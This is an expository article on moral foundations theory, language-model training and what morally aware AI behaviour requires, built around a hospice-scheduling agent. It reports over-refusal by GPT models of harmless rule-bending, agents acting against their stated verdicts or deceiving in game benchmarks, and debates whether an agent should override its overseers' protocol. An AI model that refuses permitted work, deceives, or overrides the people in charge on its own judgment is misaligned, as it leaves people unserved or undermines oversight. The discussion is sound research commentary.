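# Moral foundations in AI systems and what morally aware behaviour requires

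## Moral foundations theory and how language models learn

Moral foundations theory is the theory in social psychology that people everywhere start out with a handful of intuitive concerns, among them care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004 to explain why moral codes around the world resemble each other in some ways and clash in others.

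Computer scientists have since borrowed moral foundations theory. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) divides their work into training language models on data labelled with the foundations and studying which foundations appear in models' answers. Both bear on the larger question of whether an AI system can hold moral knowledge in a form that affects what it does, and what else it would need before its behaviour counted as morally aware. The theory is about human minds, though, and a language model acquires its knowledge very differently.

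### Judgement first, reasons afterwards

A moral intuition is a quick judgement that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. Haidt (2001) introduced the idea in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday from college. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer for having the secret. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong, then look for a reason. They bring up inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They suggest that the pair will suffer emotionally, though the story rules that out. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

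This is hard to reconcile with the view that dominated moral psychology at the time. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, held that people reach moral judgements by reasoning about harm, rights and fairness. On that view, someone who runs out of reasons for a judgement should drop it. In Haidt's alternative, the social intuitionist model, an intuition causes the judgement, and reasoning follows if other people ask for an explanation. That reasoning serves to defend the judgement already made.

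The model has six links, and Haidt thought four of them operate more often than the other two. A person has an intuition and makes a judgement, then searches for arguments that support it. Those arguments, spoken aloud, may trigger new intuitions in a listener. Knowing that friends have judged a certain way also influences the listener, even without any argument. In the two less frequent links, people sometimes reason privately to a conclusion that overrides a weak intuition, or imagine themselves in someone else's position and have a second intuition that competes with the first. Reasoning can therefore change minds in this model, though it tends to change other people's minds rather than the reasoner's own.

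Some of the evidence came from an earlier study, in which Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but usually still called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their judgement better than whether they saw harm in it. This finding is only a correlation, and taboo acts are the cases most likely to favour an intuitionist account. Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

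### The theory's four claims

If moral judgments come mostly from intuitions, we need to know which intuitions people have and why, and moral foundations theory offers an answer. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) reduce the theory to four claims and accept that it fails if any one of them is false.

In moral foundations theory, "innate" means only that the mind has some organisation before experience, like a first draft that experience then edits. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. Monkeys that watched a video of an adult reacting fearfully to a plastic snake learned the fear from a single viewing, but those that saw the same reaction to plastic flowers did not learn to fear flowers. Evolution had made fear of snakes easier to learn. Graham and colleagues argue that moral learning is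 probably uneven in the same way, with children readily picking up vengefulness while twenty years of Sunday stories about loving one's enemies may have little effect. The experiment tested only fear, so applying it to morality is an analogy.

Cultural learning shapes how innate moral tendencies develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and the gods, and as an adult she will begin to bow automatically when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same readiness to notice rank but may grow up with no such habit. The theory calls these tendencies "foundations" because a society can build a great deal on one and neglect another, but they make some moral systems easier to build than others.

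The claim about intuition comes from Haidt's earlier model, which holds that moral evaluations are mostly fast and automatic. The remaining claim, plurality, is that morality has several separate sources. Kohlberg thought there was one, justice, and other psychologists have proposed sensitivity to harm as the single root. Graham and colleagues reply that evolution does not particularly favour simple designs. Human ancestors faced several recurring social problems, and a mind with a specialised response to each would have done better than one that relied on general intelligence for all of them. They do not claim to know how many foundations there are, only that there is more than one.

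### The foundations, and how the list has changed

For each foundation, the theory identifies a long-standing problem, the cues that originally set off the response, and the emotions that go with it. Other cues now set off these responses too. For example, the response to one's own distressed child now extends to baby seals. The table follows Graham and colleagues.

| Foundation | Adaptive problem | Original trigger | Present-day trigger | Characteristic emotion |
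|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and caring for children | Suffering or neediness in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
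| Authority | Forming useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Sanctity | Avoiding communicable disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behaviour that people see as deviant | Disgust |

Psychologists sort the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and sanctity (many researchers say "purity") are the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. The grouping proved useful in research on politics. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

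The list of five foundations was never meant to be final. In 2012 Haidt suggested liberty as a sixth, covering resentment of domination and coercion. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* also mentions honour and ownership as candidates that researchers have explored.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced fairness with two foundations: equality, the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. People who care about equality do not reliably care about proportionality as well. Across 19 national samples, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence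 for the split, and a reason for anyone who builds on the list of foundations to treat it as provisional.

### How psychologists measure the foundations

The standard survey is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether somebody behaved cruelly, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the second, they rate their agreement with moral statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority, again from 0 to 5. Each foundation has six items, three in each part, so scores run from 0 to 30. Two further items are used to identify people who are not paying attention; one is whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness,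 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no liberty scale, so researchers who want to measure liberty add items. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* used nine, with six on economic liberty and three on the freedom to live as one likes.

The revised questionnaire, MFQ-2, drops the relevance ratings, which had made the scales less consistent and confused some researchers. Atari and colleagues were more worried that the original's five-part structure had not held up well outside Western samples. They wrote 116 candidate statements, tested them in successive rounds across several countries, and kept 36, six for each of the six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. For example, one equality item is that the world would be better if everybody earned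 the same, and one proportionality item is that people who work harder should end up richer. Because the theory puts intuition first, the team tried out many statements about emotional reactions, such as being pained when they see someone ignore another person's needs. National averages can be compared with some confidence on five of the six scales, but the team advises caution with purity because respondents in different countries used several of its items differently.

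Both questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, which fits poorly with the theory behind them. If Haidt is right, people have little insight into how they reach their moral judgements, so a rating of how much loyalty matters to them reflects their theory about themselves. Someone might rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality but be untroubled by an actual act of disloyalty. *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) presents this criticism of the original questionnaire and an instrument designed to avoid the problem.

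The Moral Foundations Vignettes are 132 scenarios of 14 to 17 words each. Each begins "You see", which makes the respondent a witness to someone else's behaviour. In a fairness vignette, a marathon runner cuts the course short to win. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year. Respondents rate how wrong the act is, from 0 to 4, and then choose the main reason it is wrong from a list covering the five foundations and liberty, or say that it is not wrong. About 30 people rated each scenario. Clifford and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least 60% of raters picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any other single foundation. The marathon scenario met both criteria, with 97% choosing fairness.

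The set also includes acts that are odd but not immoral, like drinking a whole cup of coffee with a spoon. These averaged 0.2 for wrongness, against 2.0 for the loyalty violations and 2.8 for sanctity, so the vignettes do separate immoral acts from merely strange ones. The authors removed or rewrote scenarios that mixed several concerns, which makes the vignettes cleaner but less realistic, since hard moral situations usually do mix them. The vignettes also measure judgements of other people's bad behaviour and, like the questionnaires, don't measure what the respondent would do.

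None of this settles who is right. Graham and colleagues call their project descriptive and say they are not trying to establish what is morally good. For example, the sanctity row of the table lists immigration as a present-day trigger of disgust. The claim is that some people react to immigrants this way and that an old defence against disease helps explain the reaction, which does not justify it. Likewise, a person who scores 28 on authority is, as far as the theory goes, no better or worse than one who scores 8. Haidt also cited research showing that people who follow their intuitions in matters of public policy often bring about poor or even disastrous results. Even if a machine could predict perfectly which acts people condemn, its predictions would not establish whether those acts deserved condemnation.

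### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, developers give the program part of a passage from an enormous collection of text, and it assigns probabilities to the words that might fill a gap or come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the real words more likely. It repeats this a vast number of times with different passages.

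The training text includes gossip, sermons, court rulings and quarrels over who got the bigger share. To predict such text well, a model has to pick up regularities in what people praise and condemn, even if nobody labels any of it as moral. This looks a little like the cultural learning that moral foundations theory describes, but the model has no innate first draft of morality for culture to revise, and it learns from text rather than from parents, rivals and playmates.

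When a trained model processes a sentence, it turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, drawing on the lists for the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is called an activation. BERT-base, an early model that Zangari and colleagues describe, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers and 768 numbers for each piece of text. The individual numbers are not labelled with concepts such as "care" or "loyalty". If a model carries information about these concepts, it may be spread over many numbers, and researchers need special methods to find it.

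Haidt's comparison of intuition and reasoning fits language models awkwardly. He lists pattern matching and parallel processing as features of intuition, and both fairly describe what happens in a model's layers. But he also lists intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it, while reasoning can move to any machine able to follow rules. A language model has intuition's processing style without the body, and his list gives no way to decide which feature matters more.

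Pretraining alone produces a model that continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a threat. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds by giving it examples of good answers to imitate and rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. This trains the model to respond as an assistant, refuse some requests and take a particular tone on moral questions. Post-training adjusts the parameters set in pretraining, and it can change how a model answers a moral question without teaching it anything new about morality.

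## What it would mean for an AI system to have moral knowledge and act on it

Saying that an AI system "has" moral knowledge can mean at least four things: that it can describe human moral concerns when asked, that it represents them internally, that it uses them in choosing what to do, or that it cares about them. Researchers often don't specify which they mean. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 never defined the moral terms they used.

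### A patient in pain and an unanswered call

Suppose a hospice uses an AI agent to schedule its nurses' home visits. At nine in the evening, a patient's daughter writes that her father's medication has stopped controlling his pain. His next visit is at seven in the morning. A nurse on shift is ten minutes away, and the agent has the software permissions to send her. But under the hospice's protocol, only the duty manager can approve an unplanned night visit, and the manager isn't answering the phone. If the agent follows protocol, the man will probably be in pain for ten hours. In terms of moral foundations theory, care favours sending the nurse and authority favours waiting.

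Describing is the easiest of the four to check. Someone can give a model the case, ask what matters morally in it, and compare the answer with what thoughtful people say. Current models do well at this. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) took 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes, listing the points a good analysis should cover, and asked models to do the same. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and even Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, covered 81%. These figures are approximate because another language model judged which points matched. Still, a capable model asked about the hospice would very likely mention the man's pain, the manager's authority and the other patients who might need the nurse.

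The daughter hasn't asked for a moral analysis, though, and her message arrives in a queue with forty others about parking and prescriptions. For the agent to represent her father's suffering as it processes the message, its activations have to contain a pattern that recurs when someone is suffering, however people word it. The usual evidence for such a pattern comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations and then test on new messages. A system might have learned enough from commentary on end-of-life care to reproduce the standard points on request, and still have no general marker of suffering that becomes active while it works through a scheduling queue.

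Even if the pattern exists, it may not affect what the agent does. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the input or the model and see how the agent's choice responds. If the daughter had written that her father was sleeping comfortably, the agent should leave the rota alone, but misspelling his name should make no difference. Altering the internal pattern is a more direct test. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal record of the board, and its behaviour changed when researchers interfered with that record. The equivalent result in the hospice case would be that the scheduler stops sending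 the nurse once researchers suppress its marker for suffering.

There is some evidence of a gap between describing moral knowledge and using it. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts, but when it ran as an agent it often helped with them on request. It refused outright in a control case where the user's intent was openly malicious. The gap was clearest for acts that harm nobody, which allows a charitable reading, since a person can disapprove of something harmless and still think it isn't their place to stop it. That reading wouldn't excuse a scheduler that called the man's pain urgent and then left him until morning, because the delay would harm him.

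Caring about the man's pain would mean treating its relief as worth pursuing for his sake. Signs of this might include calling the manager again, looking for another route, and checking on the man afterwards, all without instructions. None of these signs is conclusive, because training could instil each habit separately. A system can also use information about pain without caring about it, as a triage formula does when it multiplies a pain score by three to rank patients. Philosophers disagree about whether caring requires feeling.

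The later abilities do not always depend on the earlier ones, either. The philosopher Seth Lazar notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that someone can be terrible at understanding moral reasons and still be disposed to do the right thing. Likewise, a hospice could program its scheduler to send a nurse whenever a pain score passes 8, and the scheduler would respond to pain without being able to explain why pain matters. To embody moral knowledge, a system needs the middle two abilities. It has to hold the knowledge internally, and the knowledge has to affect what it does.

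### Swoboda and Lauwaert on embodied values

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) argues that AI systems can already have moral knowledge and act on it. The paper disputes the neutrality thesis, which holds that technology has no values of its own and that any values involved belong to the people who make or use it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, a well-known defender of the thesis, defines a value as an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates action. A bridge makes no decisions and endorses nothing, so in Pitt's view it has no values.

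Swoboda and Lauwaert largely accept this account of values and use it to argue against Pitt. They hold that a value's function is to rank options and motivate the choice of a higher-ranked one. For example, someone who values honesty but can't afford a book in an unguarded bookshop ranks putting it back above slipping it into a bag. Artificial agents also have goals, which represent preferred states of affairs, and they choose actions that bring those states about. So if designers give an agent an internal model that ranks options by honesty, and the agent reliably chooses accordingly, then the agent embodies honesty. A cash machine hands out the right money but doesn't embody honesty, because it has no representation of it.

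Swoboda and Lauwaert take their evidence from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which Pan and colleagues labelled actions for deception, killing, stealing and other wrongs. One agent learned by trial and error to collect achievements in the games. A second version also had an "artificial conscience", a language model that had learned people's everyday moral verdicts. It scored the immorality of each action, and a high score lowered the agent's expected reward for that action. The version with the conscience behaved better in ten of thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Agents based on GPT-4 behaved better when instructed to be moral in every category except deception, where they were only slightly worse. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience's training data did not clearly label white lies as wrong, or that betrayal was sometimes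 the more ethical option in a game. They did not have the data to check.

Much depends on the functional definition of value. Pitt's definition includes endorsement, and an agent that ranks options and picks the highest has not obviously endorsed anything. A defender of Pitt can therefore say that the functional definition assumes the point in dispute. Swoboda and Lauwaert could fairly ask what endorsement adds and whether it would ever affect conduct. The game results can't settle that disagreement, since both sides can accept them.

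The cash machine raises a harder problem. Swoboda and Lauwaert say that a technology is value-laden if its design gives good reason to expect results in line with a value. By that standard, a cash machine is value-laden, with honesty as the value. Their further condition that the system must represent moral concepts explicitly rules it out, but behaviour in a game can't show whether an agent meets that condition. We know the artificial conscience has a moral score because its designers put it there, whereas we infer that GPT-4 with ethical instructions has a moral model because it behaves better.

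A system can also rank actions and choose among them as designed while its ranking misses what matters. As Swoboda and Lauwaert describe it, the conscience scores short statements of an action, such as "I return the book on its shelf". A hospice scheduler with the same device might have to score "I send the nurse without the manager's approval". That statement includes the broken rule but not the man's pain, so it could easily get a bad score.

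The argument still works against the claim that no technology can have values, provided that "value" is used in its functional sense. It shows that a system can use moral information to make choices. Swoboda and Lauwaert claim only this, and they leave open whether AI could ever have consciousness, beliefs or desires.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Swoboda and Lauwaert take their distinction between the cash machine and the moral agent from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and so does any hospice scheduler. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cockpit alarm that warns of a collision, or a scheduler with a fixed rule to page a doctor when a pain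 score passes 8.

Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in many kinds of situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor says they act from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can do the same and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents because he considers full agents too ambitious a goal and implicit ones too modest.

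*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), an earlier version of the argument, is more guarded. In it, an explicit agent has general principles or at least acts as if it had them, and may sometimes differ from an implicit agent only in degree. This fits language models better. Nobody writes a rule about hospice nurses into a language model, so it isn't implicit in the way a cash machine is. But its behaviour might come from general principles or from a very large stock of trained reactions, and a conversation with the model won't reveal which.

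Moor's proposed test of competence holds up less well today. Because people disagree about ethics, he thought the best evidence of a robot's competence would be its justifications. If they were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, the robot would count as competent in that area. Lazar observes that current language models can easily generate justifications for any side of a problem. A scheduler that left the man in pain could therefore pass Moor's test by arguing persuasively that it was respecting clinical procedures.

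### Rest's four components

The psychologist James Rest asked what has to happen in a person's mind for them to behave morally. *Four Components of Acting Morally* (Narvaez and Rest, 1995) presents his answer: sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. Many later researchers call the last one moral action or implementation. The definitions in the table draw on two papers that use Rest's model: a review, *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years*, and *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience*, which is about learning through court hearings.

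| Component | What it involves | What the hospice agent would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Noticing that a situation has moral features and who is affected | Recognise the daughter's message as a report of suffering that a visit could relieve | File it as a routine request to change an appointment |
| Judgement | Working out what would be right | Weigh ten hours of pain against the manager's authority and other patients' needs | Apply the protocol without considering the pain, or ignore the reasons for the protocol |
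| Motivation | Putting moral values ahead of competing aims | Give the man's relief priority over a tidy rota | Conclude that he needs help, then keep the rota tidy anyway |
| Character | Carrying the decision through despite obstacles | Try the deputy manager and the on-call doctor | Stop after one unanswered call |

If any one of these four steps fails, the man stays in pain. It also matters which step failed, because better moral reasoning won't help an agent that never noticed the message. Some researchers reserve "moral awareness" for the first step. *Chinese insurance agents in "bad barrels"* cites Reynolds, who defines awareness as determining that a situation has moral content, and sensitivity as the ability to determine this. Morally aware behaviour also requires the later steps.

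Sensitivity is easy to overlook because the people who write test questions usually pick out the morally relevant details for the model. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found only one that gave the model a raw stream of information and required it to find the moral details itself. A two-line summary of the hospice case would likewise give the model every detail it should have had to notice for itself.

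Motivation is harder to carry over from people to machines. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of ethics in the treatment of swallowing disorders, describes it as putting values such as dignity and autonomy ahead of time pressure, hierarchy and fear of lawsuits. Most of the material it reviewed concerned sensitivity and judgement, with little on motivation or action. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities (2026)*, a classification of language model skills, instead defines moral motivation as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. Researchers can measure that consistency, but it is a much weaker requirement, since an agent that declared that protocol always comes first and then left every patient waiting would meet it.

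It is unclear how much character we should want an AI system to have. The dysphagia review says that moral action often requires resisting institutional norms, and a hospice might reasonably not want its software to do that. The protocol may exist because the night nurse is the only person available to care for a dying patient across town. Moor also separates competence from authority to decide. A person could justifiably prefer to choose her own dinner even if a robot were competent to choose it for her.

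An AI system can also be too deferential to rules. Lazar's group tested whether models would help people get around absurd, unjust or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. In the hospice, though, the agent can do a lot without breaking any rule, such as call the deputy manager and tell the daughter how to reach a doctor.

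*Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* makes a more basic criticism of Rest's model, classing it as rationalist, with a direct sequence from recognising an issue to acting on it. Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which judgement comes first and reasoning follows, does not fit that sequence well. But the dispute is mostly about the order of events in human minds. Whatever the order, the four components are a useful list of places where an agent's conduct can break down.

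### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues drew a distinction in *Nature* that applies across these lists. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, while moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026).

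Two schedulers could both send the nurse for different reasons. One does so because the man is in pain, the other because it has learned to prioritise messages containing the word "complaint", which his daughter happened to use. If she had described the same pain without that word, the second scheduler would have left her father until morning. May's own example is that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday, so a competent model's verdict shouldn't depend on the day. The *Nature* paper is largely about how to build tests of this kind, and it identifies three obstacles.

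Freire and colleagues trace the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In his account, competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge in practice. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, so performance can fall short of competence. The usual worry about language models is the reverse, that their performance may exceed their competence.

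Other researchers use "moral competence" differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which the "complaint" scheduler sometimes does by luck. Freire and colleagues describe a strong sense that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and conclude that current language models lack it. Two papers with opposite findings about moral competence may therefore not disagree.

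Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to avoid arguments about motives by looking only at the structure of behaviour. They want an agent's choices to stay the same when a situation is reworded, to shift in only one direction (if they shift at all) as the stakes rise, and not to look random. The agent should also take any option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits. In one of their three test cases, which closely resembles the hospice, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a growing chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. None of the nine models they tested met the conditions in all three cases, and in some situations rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. If a choice depends that heavily on phrasing, moral considerations can't be determining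 it.

Libert and colleagues present their four conditions as a minimum rather than a target, and meeting them would not establish competence in Haas and colleagues' sense. A hospice agent that did whatever the manager approved and nothing else could meet all four without registering anybody's pain.

### Would people pass?

People often fall short of the stricter standard too. Their general moral values poorly predict what they do in everyday life, which *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* tries to explain. Irrelevant details sway both people and models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, across many pairs. In 26 of 30 sets, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's ranking of moral principles or the way its choices failed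 to form a ranking. The team read each choice from the model's first word, before any written reasoning, which may have made the models look less stable than they are in use. But they note that human choices show similar reversals.

Haidt's work strengthens the objection. Most people who condemned Julie and Mark did so immediately and looked for reasons afterwards. If competence means acting on the right considerations, much ordinary decent behaviour may not count as competent. For example, a human coordinator might send the nurse because the daughter sounded like the coordinator's own sister.

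This can be partly answered. Haidt's participants struggled to explain their judgements, but competence concerns what produces a judgement. A coordinator who reacts quickly could be responding to the man's pain even if she could never explain her reaction. Competence in Chomsky's sense also allows for slips, so an occasional lapse doesn't show that a person or a model lacks it.

Lazar answers that people, though incoherent, have supports around them, such as institutions that hold them to account and informal pressure from others. A coordinator who ignored the daughter's message would hear about it from her, colleagues and perhaps a regulator. An AI scheduler may have fewer such checks. If it also runs in hundreds of hospices at once, a dependence on the word "complaint" would fail patients in all of them. Haas and colleagues similarly say that competence is likely the best evidence of reliable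 performance at scale.

The objection defeats an all-or-nothing standard. Moor wrote that robots don't have to be perfect to be ethically competent, any more than people do. It would be reasonable to give people and machines the same tests and compare them by degree. But if people also fail some of those tests, that gives a hospice no assurance about how its scheduler will handle a message unlike any it has handled before.

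### Requirements for morally aware behaviour

These accounts suggest the following working list. The first four items attract little dispute in principle, apart from one question about the third.

1. The system notices what matters morally without a prompt to look for it.
2. It treats what it notices as reasons, including reasons to follow a rule and signs that the rule doesn't apply.
3. It weighs those reasons, so that its choice responds to relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones. *Disputed in part:* Wasson and colleagues argue that weighing values requires choices that fit some consistent ordering. Under value pluralism, the view that genuine values can conflict with no single correct ranking, it is less clear that a system should have just one ordering, and their tests also allow for a mixture of several.
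4. It acts on the result, through its tools as well as its words.
5. It acts because of those reasons. *Disputed:* this is Haas and colleagues' standard for competence, while the definition that Kilov and colleagues give asks only for action in accordance with moral principles.
6. It keeps to its judgement under pressure and in unfamiliar situations. *Disputed in part:* steadiness is welcome, but people disagree about whether an AI agent should ever override the instructions of those in charge.
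7. It can explain its choice. *Disputed:* Moor treated justifications as the best evidence of competence, but people often can't give the real reasons for their own judgements, and language models can produce convincing reasons for almost anything.
8. It cares about the people affected. *Disputed:* Freire and colleagues include concern for others in the strong sense of competence, but a system could meet every earlier requirement without it.
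9. It has consciousness and free will. *Disputed:* Moor requires these only of full ethical agents, and Swoboda and Lauwaert think that a system can embody values without them.

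## Choosing a theory of moral psychology and deciding what authority to give it

Developers who want a system to notice what matters morally first have to decide what that includes. The labels for their training examples and the marking schemes for their tests rest on some theory of morality, even if nobody chose one on purpose. Many AI researchers have taken their labels from moral foundations theory. Whether they chose well depends partly on how accurately the theory describes people and partly on how they use the labels, since the theory includes no rule for which of people's judgements a system should act on.

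### The evidence from questionnaires

The main evidence for the five foundations is the way people's questionnaire answers cluster. If loyalty is a separate concern, people who score high on one loyalty item should tend to score high on the others, more reliably than they do on care items. In 2011 Graham, Haidt and colleagues tested this on visitors to their website, YourMorals.org, who answered in English and mostly lived in the United States. A model that sorted the items into five groups fitted the answers better than one with two groups (individualizing and binding) or a single group. The scores also correlated with other measures as expected. Atari and colleagues mention, for example, that people with high care scores tended to be more empathetic, and people with high purity scores tended to be more easily disgusted.

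The five-group model often fit the data badly even when it beat its rivals. For Nilsson and Erlandsson's *The Moral Foundations taxonomy* (2015), 540 people filled out a Swedish translation of the questionnaire. The model again did better than the alternatives, but its fit was not optimal. Among the 332 people who also answered questions about politics, those more concerned about harm and fairness were more likely to identify as left-wing, and a preference for equality explained most of that link. Uppsala University's *The Politics and Geography of Morality* dismisses the sample as very small and probably unrepresentative. The university's researchers surveyed 50 Swedish municipalities in 2024. They found no significant moral difference between urban and rural Swedes, but people with different moral values voted for different parties, according to *People's moral compass is reflected in general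 elections* (2026).

The political pattern is weaker among Black Americans. Davis, Rice and colleagues (2016) gave the questionnaire to two mixed samples of Black and White respondents, the second with 490 people. In both, conservatism predicted concern with authority and purity less well among Black people than among White people. Scores were also hard to compare between the groups. Each item tracked its foundation about equally well in both groups, but a Black person and a White person who cared equally about authority could still get different authority scores. The team still considered the theory "a useful framework", PsyPost reported.

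Tests across countries have produced conflicting results. Atari and colleagues cite one team that gave a 20-item short form to people in 27 countries and concluded that the scores were not comparable. Another team found the five-part structure stable in both Western and non-Western societies.

Some of the trouble may come from the questionnaire's mix of relevance and agreement ratings. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) modelled answers from 464,229 people, and the model fitted much better when it accounted for the two formats. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) changed the list of foundations instead. None of the earlier models adequately fitted its data from 11,496 people, but a model with seven foundations did. Care and fairness stayed the same, loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity and sanctity became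 separate foundations. Questionnaires are therefore much better evidence that people have several moral concerns than that they have any particular number of them.

The division into individualizing and binding foundations does not hold well across countries. Atari and colleagues gave their revised questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 countries and looked at which foundations clustered together. In 16 countries, all six formed a single cluster. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality separated from the rest, roughly as the theory predicts, and in Peru, equality clustered with purity. A developer who summarises a system's morality as "individualizing" or "binding" relies on a pattern the team found in Ireland, New Zealand and the United States, but not in most of the countries it sampled.

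### Brain scans and the argument over innate modules

Hopp, Weber and colleagues (2023) looked for the foundations in brain activity. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* describes how they scanned 64 people who were rating short accounts of moral violations and of acts that merely broke social convention. All the moral violations engaged a shared network, much of which people also use to think about other minds. The detailed patterns within that network differed by foundation, and a machine-learning program could use them to identify which foundation's violation a person was judging.

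This result counts against the idea that all moral judgement is one undifferentiated process, but it is weaker evidence for these particular foundations. Hopp compared it to brain responses to pictures of houses and faces, which form distinct patterns within a single region. Houses are too recent for people to have evolved a specific response to them, so a distinct pattern can come from learning.

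Chen and colleagues (2025) found distinct patterns for other moral categories too. They scanned people who were simply watching a feature film, and sorted its moral content into virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. The four patterns again had a shared basis. Researchers have since looked for separate foundations inside language models in much the same way.

In 2011 the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland criticised the idea that the foundations are innate modules, meaning specialised mental mechanisms that evolution organised in advance. They thought Haidt used "innate" and "module" too loosely. They also found the list of foundations contrived, since there were equally good reasons to include other concerns, and they argued that moral modules do not fit what neuroscientists know about how the brain develops and works.

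Haidt and his co-authors replied that the theory needs only the claim that people learn some moral lessons more easily than others, not modules in a strict sense. Psychologists can show such differences in learning from behaviour before anyone finds the genes or circuits responsible, as they did with the monkeys and the plastic snake. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less specific and harder to refute. Hopp's team reported that no foundation sits in a single "moral hotspot", which fits both the looser version of the theory and what Suhler and Churchland said about the brain.

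Genetic evidence hasn't settled whether the moral foundations are innate. The political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues found that people's scores on the foundations were less heritable than their political views. Haidt objected on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the study's two items per foundation were an extremely poor measure, and that the shortest questionnaire his group endorses has 20 items. If he is right, the study shows little either way, and the claim of innateness still lacks the support that a better study might have given it.

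A developer can leave open whether moral foundations are innate, because labels based on them can be useful even if they aren't. It matters more whether the labels cover what people care about in the cases the system will handle.

### Other theories and what each would have a system look for

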